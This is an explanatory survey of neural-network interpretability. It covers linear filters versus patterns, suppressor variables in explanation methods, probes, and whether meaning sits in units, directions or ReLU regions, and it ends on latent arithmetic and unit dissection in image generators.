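The distinction corresponds roughly to the one between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model, such as a classifier, computes the signal from the data. A linear generative model describes each recording as the pattern multiplied by the signal, plus noise. Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear discriminative model has exactly one corresponding linear generative model whose noise is uncorrelated with the extracted signal. Computing it takes no further training, only the classifier's weights and a sample of its data to estimate the covariances. This generative model is readable because it has one vector for each signal, unlike the deep networks that generate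 images.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the extracted signal is the one people care about. If a poor classifier outputs a mixture of brain signal and heartbeat, its pattern will show where that mixture appears, so Haufe and colleagues recommend checking a classifier's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

They tested the method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 recordings from an 8-by-8 grid of sensors. The signal appeared in the two left corners of the grid, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the two upper corners. The weights of an ordinary linear classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. The patterns computed from the classifiers had correlations with it between 0.96 and 0.99.

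Many researchers hoped to make weights more readable by penalising the classifier for using too many inputs, which pushes most weights to zero. In the simulation this raised the correlation only to 0.65, and the weights were still large in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. Having fewer non-zero weights makes them easier to look at, but some may still belong to suppressors.

The true patterns are unknown in real brain data, so the researchers used a test based on physics. They recorded a person resting with closed eyes in the driver's seat of a car, using 59 scalp electrodes, and extracted five rhythms. They then measured how well a single electrical source inside the head could account for each pattern and filter. The fit had a correlation of at least 0.96 for the patterns and between 0.27 and 0.56 for the filters. The best-fitting sources for the filters all lay at the surface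 of the brain, and the researchers remark that these sources would have ended up in the skull or even the skin if the search had allowed it.

### What a pattern leaves out

One criticism of patterns is that they depend on the weights only through the classifier's outputs. A pattern consists of the covariances between the inputs and the output, so two classifiers with the same outputs have the same pattern, even if their weights differ. The criticism is stronger for classifiers fitted by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared errors. Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern is then proportional to the covariance between each input and the true label, which can be calculated without training a classifier. They accept that interpreting such a classifier adds nothing to an analysis of one input at a time.

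The criticism is correct, and how much it matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Neuroscientists want to learn about the brain rather than the classifier, so a pattern is useful to them. Someone who wants to know what a model will do needs the filter. If the second electrode comes loose and records only zeros, the output changes from s to s + d, and the heartbeat contaminates every prediction. A reader could foresee this failure from the electrode's weight of −1, but might conclude from the 0 in the pattern that the electrode could be thrown away.

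### Explanation methods and suppressor variables

Most programs that explain a model's decisions give each input a score and display the scores as a heat map. Like the neuroscientists, their users often want to learn about the world from the model. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. Suppose a substance in the blood indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A good model will use the patient's sex to correct for this difference. A doctor who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

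To find out which explanation methods lead to this mistake, the researchers used the same 8-by-8 layout, with signal in the left corners and a distractor in the upper corners. They counted a pixel as important only if it was statistically related to the class. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, trained linear classifiers on them, and measured how well each method ranked the important pixels above the rest. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

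At the highest signal strength the classifiers were almost perfect, but many of the explanations were not. Permutation importance, which shuffles the values of one input and measures how much worse the predictions become, levelled off at a score of about 0.6. It gave much more credit to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal. LIME, which fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one example and reports its weights, also levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs, did moderately well. Haufe's pattern and several methods built on the same idea approached a perfect score.

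This ranking depends largely on how importance is defined. If a pixel counts as important when it is related to the class, a method that measures this relation will score well, while a method that measures influence on the model will lose points for correctly marking a suppressor as influential. Wilming and his co-authors recognise that the inputs related to the class are not the same set as those that influence the model, but they argue that people who look at a heat map normally expect to see the inputs related to the class.

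Their results also suggest a weakness in the best-performing methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which apply patterns layer by layer in a network. These methods are supposed to explain individual images, but their maps for one image closely matched their average maps over all images and barely resembled the image itself. The researchers suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps. Such a map may describe the class well and still explain little about why the model classified this particular image as it did.

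Simulations cannot rule out that the failures came from unlucky settings, so Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out exact formulas for a problem with two inputs. The first contains the class, coded as 1 or −1, plus noise. The second contains only noise. The two noises have standard deviations s1 and s2 and a correlation of c. The weights of the best classifier, scaled to a total length of 1, are

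w1 = α and w2 = −α · c · s1/s2, where α = 1/√(1 + (c · s1/s2)²).

The second weight is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated. Permutation importance, measured as the increase in squared error, is 2α + 2α²c²s1² for the informative input and 2α²c²s1² for the suppressor. If both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.6, these are about 2.24 and 0.53, so the suppressor scores almost a quarter as high as the informative input. More data would not change this, because the formulas already describe the ideal classifier. The pattern gives the suppressor zero for every value of c.

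Their analysis also covers pixel flipping, a popular test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The test deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highly and checks whether the model's performance drops. Deleting a suppressor lowers performance, so an explanation that highlights suppressors passes. This is reasonable for a test of faithfulness, but passing it is no evidence that the highlighted inputs are related to the disease.

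All of these classifiers were linear. Haufe and colleagues expected nonlinear models to pose the same difficulty and to allow an exact conversion from filter to pattern only in special cases. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) offer an approximate conversion called PatternLocal. It takes a linear approximation of the model near one input, such as the one LIME produces, and converts its weights into a pattern. On synthetic images where they knew which pixels contained the signal, PatternLocal attributed less importance to irrelevant pixels than the methods they compared it with. But because each approximation holds only near its input, each input gets a separate pattern, and a complete account of the model would need a great many of them.

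### Filters and patterns inside a network

The inputs to a linear classifier can be pixels, electrode readings or the activations of a layer in a larger network. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from these activations, such as whether a photograph was taken near water. They then tend to treat the probe's weight vector as the direction in which the network represents the property. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that this repeats the mistake made with the brain maps, because a probe is a filter.

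A pattern is even easier to calculate. It is the average activation over examples that have the property minus the average over examples that don't. This difference of means shows how the activations change with the property, provided that nothing else differs systematically between the two groups. If all the photographs near water are also darker, the difference will include the effect of darkness.

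The choice matters when someone wants a network to ignore a property. Suppose the two electrode readings, x1 and x2, are activations that feed into a later unit. A unit with weights (1, 1) computes x1 + x2 = s + 2d, which still contains the signal s, even though its weights are perpendicular to the filter (1, −1). A unit with weights (0, 1), which are perpendicular to the pattern (1, 0), computes d alone. So a unit ignores the signal if its weights are perpendicular to the pattern, but may not if they are only perpendicular to the filter.

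Fel and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds. In their training images, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so a classifier could succeed using only the background. They trained small classifiers on the activations of DINOv2, an existing image model, and penalized them for relying on a direction meant to represent the background. They then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each classifier handled worst. A linear classifier reached about 61% when the direction was a filter designed to separate the backgrounds as well as possible, and above 95% with penalties along the difference of means.

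They also tried a range of directions from the filter to the pattern and beyond it. Accuracy rose steeply towards the difference of means and then stayed level for a while, so the experiment supports using patterns over filters but doesn't show that this particular pattern is the best choice. It also covers only one property in one image model.

The same paper applies the distinction to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. One set of weights, which Fel and colleagues identify with filters, detects whether a direction is present. Another set, which they identify with patterns, writes it back into the sum. They recommend using the first set to detect a property and the second to specify what a model should ignore. The incoming and outgoing weights of an ordinary unit differ in the same way. Two different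 directions in a network may therefore both be correct answers to the question of which one stands for "water".

### Lipton's case against readable linear models

Someone who confuses filters with patterns misunderstands what the weights mean. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton raised other objections to the idea that linear models are readable by default.

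His first concerns size. He suggests that a model is transparent in a strong sense if a person can take in all of it and work through its calculation in a reasonable time. A linear model with five inputs passes this test, but one with thousands does not, even though each step is only a multiplication. By this test, a small neural network could be more transparent than a large linear model. This problem has little to do with hyperplanes, since a long list of rules or a deep decision tree fails in the same way.

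Another objection is that a weight is only as meaningful as its input. To match the accuracy of deep networks, linear models often need engineered inputs, such as several hospital measurements combined into one adjusted and rescaled quantity. A weight of 0.7 on this quantity does not tell a doctor much. A deep network may be harder to follow on the inside, but it often starts from raw data that people understand. Lipton therefore sees a trade-off between the two. He does grant linear models an advantage in training, because mathematicians can prove that the procedure reaches a unique solution. Proofs since 2020 also show that some kinds of explanation are quick to compute for a single perceptron but not for deeper networks.

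Lipton also warns that weights are fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination could be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Suppose older people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu. If the model has no input for age, vaccination partly stands in for it and may appear to raise the risk. Adding age may reverse the sign of the weight.

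The effect is strongest when two inputs are nearly identical. Suppose an ice cream stall has two thermometers on the same wall. On one day they show 10.0 and 10.1 degrees, and on another 20.0 and 19.9. The owner fits a linear model without a constant to predict how many litres the stall will sell. For three slightly different sales records, the table shows the fitted weights, the pattern over the two days, and the prediction for a day when the thermometers show 15.0 and 15.1.

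| Litres sold on the two days | Weights | Pattern | Predicted litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.1 and 39.9 | (1, 1) | (0.51, 0.49) | 30.1 |
| 20.0 and 40.0 | (2, 0) | (0.50, 0.49) | 30.0 |
| 19.7 and 40.3 | (5, −3) | (0.49, 0.48) | 29.7 |

The sales differ by at most 2%, and so do the predictions, but the weight of the second thermometer goes from 1 to 0 to −3. Someone who read the weights as effects would conclude from the first record that a higher reading on this thermometer means more sales, from the second that it makes no difference, and from the third that it means fewer. More days of data would make the weights steadier, but the closer the two thermometers agree, the more data this requires.

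The pattern hardly changes across the three cases, with both thermometer readings rising by about half a degree for each extra litre sold. It is stable because it depends on the weights only through the predictions, which is also why critics find it uninformative.

The three sets of weights belong to three different models, rather than being competing readings of one, and the models' predictions differ when the thermometers disagree. If the second thermometer ends up in the sun and shows 30 degrees while the first shows 15, the models predict sales of 45, 30 and −15 litres. The owner can read each model exactly and foresee this from its weights. But the owner cannot learn from the weights how much each thermometer matters to ice cream sales, because the three models fit the data almost equally well.

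## 2013 to 2022: whether meaning sits in units, directions or regions

The owner of the ice cream stall could read a model's weights because each one multiplied a thermometer reading. In a deep network, most weights connect hidden units, and nobody has labelled what those units measure. Before we can read the weights, we have to find out which parts of a layer have a meaning.

Between 2013 and 2022, researchers considered whether meaning sits in single units, in directions that combine many units, or in the regions formed by a network's hyperplanes. The best-known evidence for directions came from language, while the dispute about units mostly concerned image recognition.

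### Word analogies and arbitrary axes

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published a fast way to learn word embeddings from text. Their models give each word two vectors, one for the word itself and a neighbour vector for when it appears near other words. Training raises the dot product between a word's vector and the neighbour vectors of words that often occur near it. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so it is a weighted sum in which one vector's entries are the weights.

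The differences between embeddings turned out to follow regular patterns. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", so king − man + woman is close to the vector for "queen". In the following invented example, the first original coordinate stands for royalty and the second for gender.

| Word | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 1) | (1.4, −0.2) |
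| woman | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| king | (4, 1) | (3.2, −2.6) |
| queen | (4, 3) | (4.8, −1.4) |

King − man + woman gives queen on both sets of axes, at (4, 3) on the original axes and (4.8, −1.4) on the rotated ones. But the rotated coordinates no longer stand for royalty and gender. The steps from man to woman and from man to king now each change both coordinates.

A dot product stays the same if we rotate both of its vectors together. If we apply the same rotation to all the word vectors and neighbour vectors, the model therefore makes the same predictions, and its training error gives no reason to prefer one set of axes. This kind of non-uniqueness is harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, infer that single coordinates of word embeddings are unlikely to have a meaning, even though directions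 do.

The training error leaves even more freedom than this. We could double the first coordinate of every word vector and halve the first coordinate of every neighbour vector without changing the dot products between words and neighbours. King − man + woman would still equal queen in the example. But the distances between words would change, and in a real vocabulary a different word might then be nearest to the result.

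The analogies are also less reliable than the famous example suggests. GloVe embeddings, which Stanford researchers published in 2014, reached about 75% accuracy on the original analogy test. Most of that test's questions about meaning concern places, such as countries and their capitals. In 2016, Anna Gladkova, Aleksandr Drozd and Satoshi Matsuoka built a larger and more varied test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), on which GloVe embeddings scored under 30%. The usual scoring also raises accuracy by excluding the three words in the question from the possible answers. Without this rule, the nearest word to king − man + woman is often "king".

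Some relations in BATS can't be represented in any embedding by adding a fixed vector. For example, if adding a vector v to "hot" gave "cold", then adding v to "cold" would have to give "hot", because each word is the opposite of the other. Adding v twice would then return to "hot", which is only possible if v is zero. The same argument applies to synonyms. A low score on these relations shows only that the embeddings don't encode them as a fixed vector, and the embeddings may still contain the information in another form. The general claim that models represent features as directions, which researchers later called the linear representation hypothesis, doesn't require every relation to be a fixed vector.

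### Random directions in image networks

The units of an image classifier apply a nonlinear function, so the argument from rotation does not hold for them. Researchers had often interpreted these units by looking for the pictures that activate each one most. If a unit's top pictures all contain wheels, for example, a natural interpretation is that the unit detects wheels.

Szegedy and colleagues did the same with random directions. They treated a layer's activations as a vector, multiplied each activation by a random weight, added the results, and looked for the pictures with the highest total. Testing a single unit is the special case where that unit has a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 0.

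Szegedy and colleagues first tested a network that recognises handwritten digits, using pictures it had not seen in training. The digits that activated one unit most strongly shared a diagonal straight stroke, while those that scored highest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They repeated the experiment on AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, and again found that the top-scoring pictures for random directions had as much in common as those for single units. They concluded that meaning in the upper layers belongs to the space as a whole, and that the units' axes are no better than random ones for inspecting it.

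This evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers judged the pictures by eye and described the common property after seeing them. Some of their descriptions are loose, such as that of a unit sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight stroke. If people can add "or" freely, they can find a description for many sets of pictures.

The top pictures are also an unrepresentative sample. A trained classifier tends to give similar pictures similar activations, so if one picture of a 2 scores very highly in some direction, other pictures of a 2 probably will too. The few highest-scoring pictures out of thousands may then look alike even if many different kinds of picture score only slightly lower. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis does not explain a network's behaviour on the rest of its inputs.

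### Matching units to labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced judgement by eye with a measurement. The method works on convolutional networks such as AlexNet, in which a unit computes the same weighted sum at every position in a picture. This produces a grid of activations showing where the unit responds.

They assembled a collection of pictures called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, parts of objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so the collection records which pixels belong to a lamp. The method then compares each unit with each concept:

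1. Run all the pictures through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its picture and mark the area where the unit is above the threshold.
4. Divide the area that the marks share with the concept's labels by the total area that either of them covers, adding up over all the relevant pictures.

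If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,000 pixels, and 500 pixels are in both, the score is 500 / 1,500, or about 0.33. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its score for some concept is above 0.04, and they label it with its best-scoring concept. This threshold is low enough that an overlap of 80 pixels would pass in the lamp example, even though 92% of the pixels the unit marks would lie outside lamps. The researchers report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

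Human raters also checked the automatic labels. One group had found 194 of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer interpretable. For these units, a second group accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written labels. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. So the method works best in the upper layers, where many units respond to objects. Researchers later applied it to networks that generate images.

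### What rotation does to the detectors

Bau and colleagues used this measure to test the conclusion of Szegedy and colleagues. If most directions are equally meaningful, rotating a layer's axes should produce different detectors but about the same number. If training aligns concepts with units, rotation should leave fewer detectors.

"Network Dissection" (2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Each new coordinate was a weighted sum of all 256 units, with weights typically about 1/16 in size. The number of distinct concepts detected by individual coordinates fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced the number less.

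The rotated layer contains the same information, because the next layer could undo the rotation with its own weights. In the journal version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked that a network can also learn to do this. They froze AlexNet's lower layers and retrained its upper layers from scratch, once with the lower layers' output rotated and once without. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. They also counted detectors again in two other networks, using ten rotations on each, and the number of detectors fell in both.

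The two groups disagreed partly because Szegedy and colleagues looked at a few pictures with the highest activations, while Network Dissection counts every position where a unit's activation is above its threshold and every position where the concept appears. Zhou and colleagues found cases where this difference matters. For example, the top pictures for one rotated direction consistently showed heads, but over the whole collection the direction matched heads less well than a single unit did.

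The two groups also defined success differently. Szegedy and colleagues accepted any property that the pictures visibly shared, including the shape of a stroke. Network Dissection counts only concepts from a fixed list, and counts each concept once, however many detectors it has. A direction that responds to a visible property missing from that list would therefore count for Szegedy and colleagues but not in Network Dissection. Some of the earlier evidence also came from handwritten digits, for which Broden has no suitable labels.

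The later measurement is better evidence on whether units match familiar visual concepts. It seems to rule out that any direction matches them as well as a unit does. But it only compares units with random directions, so it doesn't show that units match them best.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for more interpretable directions. They grouped the activations of an early layer of ResNet50, an image classifier, into 256 clusters and used the clusters to define 256 directions. They then scored each direction by how similar the five pictures with the strongest activation along it were to each other, as measured by another network. The cluster directions scored higher on average than the layer's 256 units.

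This index has the old weakness of relying on top pictures, and the researchers found that its similarity measure agreed only moderately with human judgements. So they also tried a harder task, in which a program used a direction's top pictures to predict which of two new pictures would activate it more. The program did better with the cluster directions than with the units, even when the new pictures were far from the top. Together, the studies suggest that units are easier to interpret than random directions, and that some carefully chosen directions are easier to interpret than units, at least in this layer.

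### Why units have an advantage

Recognising places does not require the concept of a lamp to have its own unit. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) trace the special status of units to the nonlinear function. They consider several such functions. The most important here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

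Suppose we change a layer's weighted sums by some reversible linear transformation, such as a rotation, before applying the function. Godfrey and colleagues work out for which transformations the next layer can always compensate with a linear transformation of its own. For a matrix A, this requires another matrix B such that

relu(A · z) = B · relu(z) for every vector z.

Swapping two units satisfies the condition, because the next layer can swap them back. Multiplying a unit's sum by a positive number also satisfies it. But a quarter turn, which changes (x, y) into (−y, x), does not. The vectors (3, −1) and (3, −2) both become (3, 0) under ReLU. If we turn them before applying ReLU, they become (1, 3) and (2, 3), and ReLU leaves them unchanged. No matrix B can map (3, 0) to both of these.

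Godfrey and colleagues prove that for ReLU the only permitted transformations are reorderings of the units combined with positive rescalings. These transformations can swap the units' axes but otherwise preserve them, and no other axes are preserved by all of them. Without a nonlinear function, every reversible linear transformation is permitted, so no axes are special.

This explains why Zhou and colleagues lost almost nothing when they rotated a layer's activations after the ReLU. The next layer could still undo the rotation. When Godfrey and colleagues rotated the sums before the ReLU in a small image classifier and retrained the later layers, accuracy fell much more than when they only reordered and rescaled the units.

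The theorem does not cover concepts, so the researchers repeated the Network Dissection experiment with and without the nonlinear function. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotating the output of a block of layers reduced the share of units that matched a concept. In a version with no ReLU on that output, rotation made no difference. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks a nonlinear function at that point, rotation slightly increased the share.

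Without the ReLU, units lost their advantage over random directions, but the networks also had far fewer units that matched a concept, whichever axes were used. Removing the ReLU did not make every direction as meaningful as the units had been. It may have left the concepts in directions that align with neither the units nor the axes of a random rotation. This result is consistent with the residual stream of a transformer, whose axes have little significance.

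A nonlinear function doesn't guarantee that units will match concepts, either. Zhou and colleagues found significantly fewer detectors when they trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, even though the network kept its ReLUs and was slightly more accurate. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes. Tripling the number of units in the last convolutional layer produced many more detectors at nearly the same accuracy. The number of readable units therefore depends partly on design choices that have little effect on accuracy.

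Godfrey and colleagues also compared separately trained networks by joining the early layers of one to the later layers of another. At most layers, reordering and rescaling the units at the join kept accuracy within about ten percentage points of the original networks'. Allowing arbitrary weighted sums of the units almost eliminated the drop in accuracy. Much of what the two networks had learned could be matched unit by unit, but some of it was spread over the units differently.

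### Regions of a small network

The third proposal is that meaning sits in regions, which reflect an effect of the nonlinear function that units and directions leave out. With ReLU, a unit's hyperplane separates the inputs that turn the unit on from those that leave it off. Together, the hyperplanes of many units divide the space into regions, and within each region the whole network is a single linear function.

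The idea is easiest to see in a network that computes exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. As Ma (2025) explains in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, a summary of a standard textbook, the inputs with the answer 1 lie at opposite corners of a square, so no single straight line can separate them from the others. A network with two hidden units can do it:

h1 = relu(x1 + x2)
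h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2 · h2

For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so y is 1. For (1, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so y is 0. For (0, 0), h1, h2 and y are all 0. The two hyperplanes are the parallel lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1, which divide the plane into three regions.

| Total x1 + x2 | Units that are on | Output y | Effective weight of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
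| Between 0 and 1 | h1 | x1 + x2 | +1 |
| Above 1 | h1 and h2 | 2 − x1 − x2 | −1 |

Whether increasing x1 raises or lowers the output therefore depends on the region. At (0.3, 0.3), increasing x1 by 0.1 raises the output from 0.6 to 0.7. At (0.8, 0.8), the same increase lowers it from 0.4 to 0.3. x1 has no single weight that applies in every region, but the network is still readable because the table describes it exactly.

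A shorter description is that the output is 0 if the total is negative, and otherwise 1 minus the distance between the total and 1. This rule uses only the direction x1 + x2 and a simple function of it, without referring to units or regions. So dividing a network into regions gives a correct description, but not necessarily the shortest one.

In *Origami in N dimensions*, Keup and Helias (2022) describe the role of the hyperplanes geometrically, comparing the effect of the ReLU to folding paper. A weighted sum plus a constant maps straight lines to straight lines, so it cannot by itself make two classes separable by a flat boundary if they were not already. The ReLU has to make them separable, and the weights only determine where it acts.

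The exclusive-or network makes one such fold. If we plot only the total, the inputs lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, with answers 0, 1 and 0. One cut cannot separate the middle point from both ends. The hidden units move these points to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), which bends the line at the middle point, so a straight cut can separate that point from both ends.

Folding makes single units harder to label. A unit that creates a useful fold tends to respond weakly to the class in the middle, while the surrounding class splits into examples that activate it strongly and examples that don't activate it at all. The examples that activate such a unit most would therefore show only one side of the fold. Keup and Helias looked for this divided response in networks they trained to name poker hands from five cards. Many units responded to a type of hand in this way, and switching off ten of the most divided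 units damaged the networks far more than switching off ten others.

### The exact classifier in each region

The method in the table also works for larger networks. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) turned it into an algorithm called OpenBox in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. For a given input, OpenBox records which hidden units are on, removes the rest, and multiplies the remaining weights layer by layer until a single set of weights connects the inputs to the output. The result is a linear classifier that agrees exactly with the network on every input in the same region. For a single input, this takes little more than matrix multiplication.

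Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on networks with ten hidden units, trained to distinguish ankle boots from bags, or coats from pullovers, in small grey pictures. They compared it with LIME, which only approximates a network with linear models. For coats and pullovers, OpenBox's predictions were identical to the network's, while LIME's were often very different. About half of the pictures were in the same region as the picture most similar to them, so OpenBox gave exactly the same weights for both.

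But exact weights are not always easy to understand. The weights for boots and bags highlighted sensible parts of the picture, such as a boot's heel. Those for coats and pullovers were cluttered, and Chu and colleagues admit that they may be hard to understand. When they trained the network so that its own weights were mostly zero and never negative, the pictures of the weights became much clearer, and accuracy on new images fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%.

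The weights in each region are also filters, so a large weight may belong to a pixel that contains no evidence of a coat and only helps cancel noise.

The greater difficulty is the number of regions. With N hidden units that are each on or off, there could be up to 2^N combinations. Many of these never occur. In the exclusive-or network, for instance, h2 cannot be on while h1 is off, so there are three regions instead of four. Chu and colleagues counted the combinations that actually occurred among their training examples:

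| Task | Hidden units | Possible combinations | Combinations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 |
| Boots and bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 |
| Coats and pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 |

These numbers are manageable, but the networks are tiny. For a network with a thousand hidden units, the upper limit on the number of regions has 302 digits. The true number would be much smaller, but it could still be far too large to list.

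OpenBox avoids listing every classifier by computing only those that the available examples use. In the worst case, though, every example lies in its own region, so a million pictures would need a million classifiers, each with a weight for every pixel. Each classifier would be correct and quick to compute, but the whole explanation would be too long to read. A shorter explanation would have to group regions or describe many of them at once.

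### The polytope proposal

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) propose grouping the regions. Each region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. They argue that neither units nor directions are quite the right parts for describing a network.

The case against locating meaning in single units is that many of them respond to several unrelated things. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and metal poles. A unit in a version of the language model GPT-2 responds to commas in lists, to words such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

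They argue against directions because length also matters. If a vector's direction stood for a feature and its length only for the feature's strength, lengthening an activation vector would not change what it means. But when they scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network eventually classified it as a cheetah. Similarly, the exclusive-or network outputs 0.8 for the input (0.4, 0.4), but doubling the input to (0.8, 0.8), which keeps its direction the same, reduces the output to 0.4.

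Black and colleagues give each region a code with one digit per unit, 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Regions separated by a single hyperplane have codes that differ in one digit, so the network usually processes their inputs in much the same way. Black and colleagues suggest that a feature might be a group of neighbouring regions with similar codes, which would avoid listing the regions one by one.

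They derived three predictions from this. The first was that a direction with several meanings would pass through several groups of regions with one meaning each. When they clustered activations from InceptionV1 and a small GPT-2, most clusters seemed to have a single meaning, such as a particular kind of animal or strings of DNA letters. Clustering the on-off codes also produced meaningful groups. But most of the main directions they extracted from the same activations with a standard statistical method also had a single meaning, so the result does not favour regions over directions.

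They also expected hyperplanes to be more densely packed between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. They measured density by counting the digits in which two codes differ and dividing by the distance between the two activation vectors. They were right, though the difference was small. It grew towards the output.

The third prediction was that stretching or shrinking an activation vector would change the predicted class where the vector crosses many hyperplanes. This was only partly correct. Shrinking a vector towards zero took it through a dense shell of hyperplanes, but stretching it often changed the class in places with few hyperplanes.

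Every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights that has learned nothing, so the existence of regions is no evidence that they carry meaning. Black and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing trained networks with untrained ones. In the untrained networks, the hyperplanes were not denser between classes, and the dense shell was missing. Training therefore seems to arrange the regions, but the features could still be directions, with the hyperplanes only keeping those directions from interfering with each other.

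Transformers give another reason to doubt that length carries much meaning. Their layers normalise each vector they take from the residual stream, which removes most of the information about its overall length. The rescaling also depends on everything else in the vector, so a feature that relied on staying within a particular region would be hard to preserve. Regions may still matter inside a layer, where the nonlinear function acts. But many transformers use smooth functions instead of ReLU, and attention multiplies activations together, so the regions in these models are only approximately linear.

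Those who think meaning sits in directions can also accept that networks are nonlinear. On their view, a layer uses its nonlinear function to compute new meaningful directions from existing ones. The output of the exclusive-or network is one example, since no weighted sum of the inputs could have produced it.

Black and colleagues write that they are not sure whether the gains of their approach outweigh its drawbacks. Directions that keep their meaning everywhere would be much simpler to work with than directions whose meaning holds only within a region. Their method also does not yet split an activation into separately understandable features. A cluster might contain pictures of dogs in snow, for example, without separating "dog" from "snow", though each feature also occurs in other pictures. If pictures vary in ten such features, each present or absent, ten directions could describe every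 combination, while the clustering approach might need up to 1,024 clusters.

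## 2015 to 2026: whether models that generate images are easier to read

Most of the networks in the dispute over units, directions and regions were classifiers. A model that generates images usually has to represent more than a classifier does. To draw a dog in snow, it has to produce both the dog and the snow. It might represent them separately, which would make it easier to read, but a network can also represent many things without separating them.

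### Arithmetic with faces

The early evidence came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into a picture, and a discriminator learns to distinguish these pictures from real photographs. Nobody decides in advance what any of the random numbers will control.

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN on about 350,000 faces and tried the kind of sum that had given "queen" with word embeddings. In one of their examples, described in the later tutorial *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), they took the latent vector for a man with glasses, subtracted the one for a man without glasses and added the one for a woman without glasses. From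 the result, the generator drew a woman with glasses. Radford and colleagues also found that which way a face is turned varies along a straight line in the latent space.

The sums were unstable with a single vector for each kind of face, so the researchers averaged three vectors for each kind. A face with glasses and a face without them usually also differ in hair, lighting and expression, and averaging reduces the effect of these other differences. *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks* (2017) reports a similar result for another kind of generator, also using averages of three vectors.

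These results suggest that some properties correspond to directions in a generator's latent space. They are weaker evidence than the word analogies, because the researchers judged a few pictures by eye instead of counting correct answers on a long test. The sums also reveal little about the hidden layers that turn the latent vector into a picture, because that vector is the generator's input.

Radford and colleagues tried to stop a generator of bedroom pictures from drawing windows. They drew boxes around 52 windows in 150 generated pictures and trained a linear classifier to distinguish activations inside the boxes from others in the same pictures. Then they deleted all 200 units with a positive weight. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and put other objects in their place. The deleted units mattered for windows as a group, but some of them may have had nothing to do with windows,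 because a classifier can give a unit a positive weight just for helping to cancel noise in other units.

### Removing trees from churches

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied Network Dissection, which matches units to labelled concepts, to an image classifier and to image generators. The classifier, VGG-16, sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The generators, which are Progressive GANs, turn 512 random numbers into a picture of a kitchen or a church.

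Both kinds of network had units that matched objects nobody had labelled during training. One unit in the classifier responded to aeroplanes, and a threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from other objects in a different photo collection with 85.6% accuracy. In the kitchen generator, a threshold on a window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would contain a large window. The classifier's units respond to objects already in the picture, while the generator's units are active before the picture exists and help to produce the objects in it.

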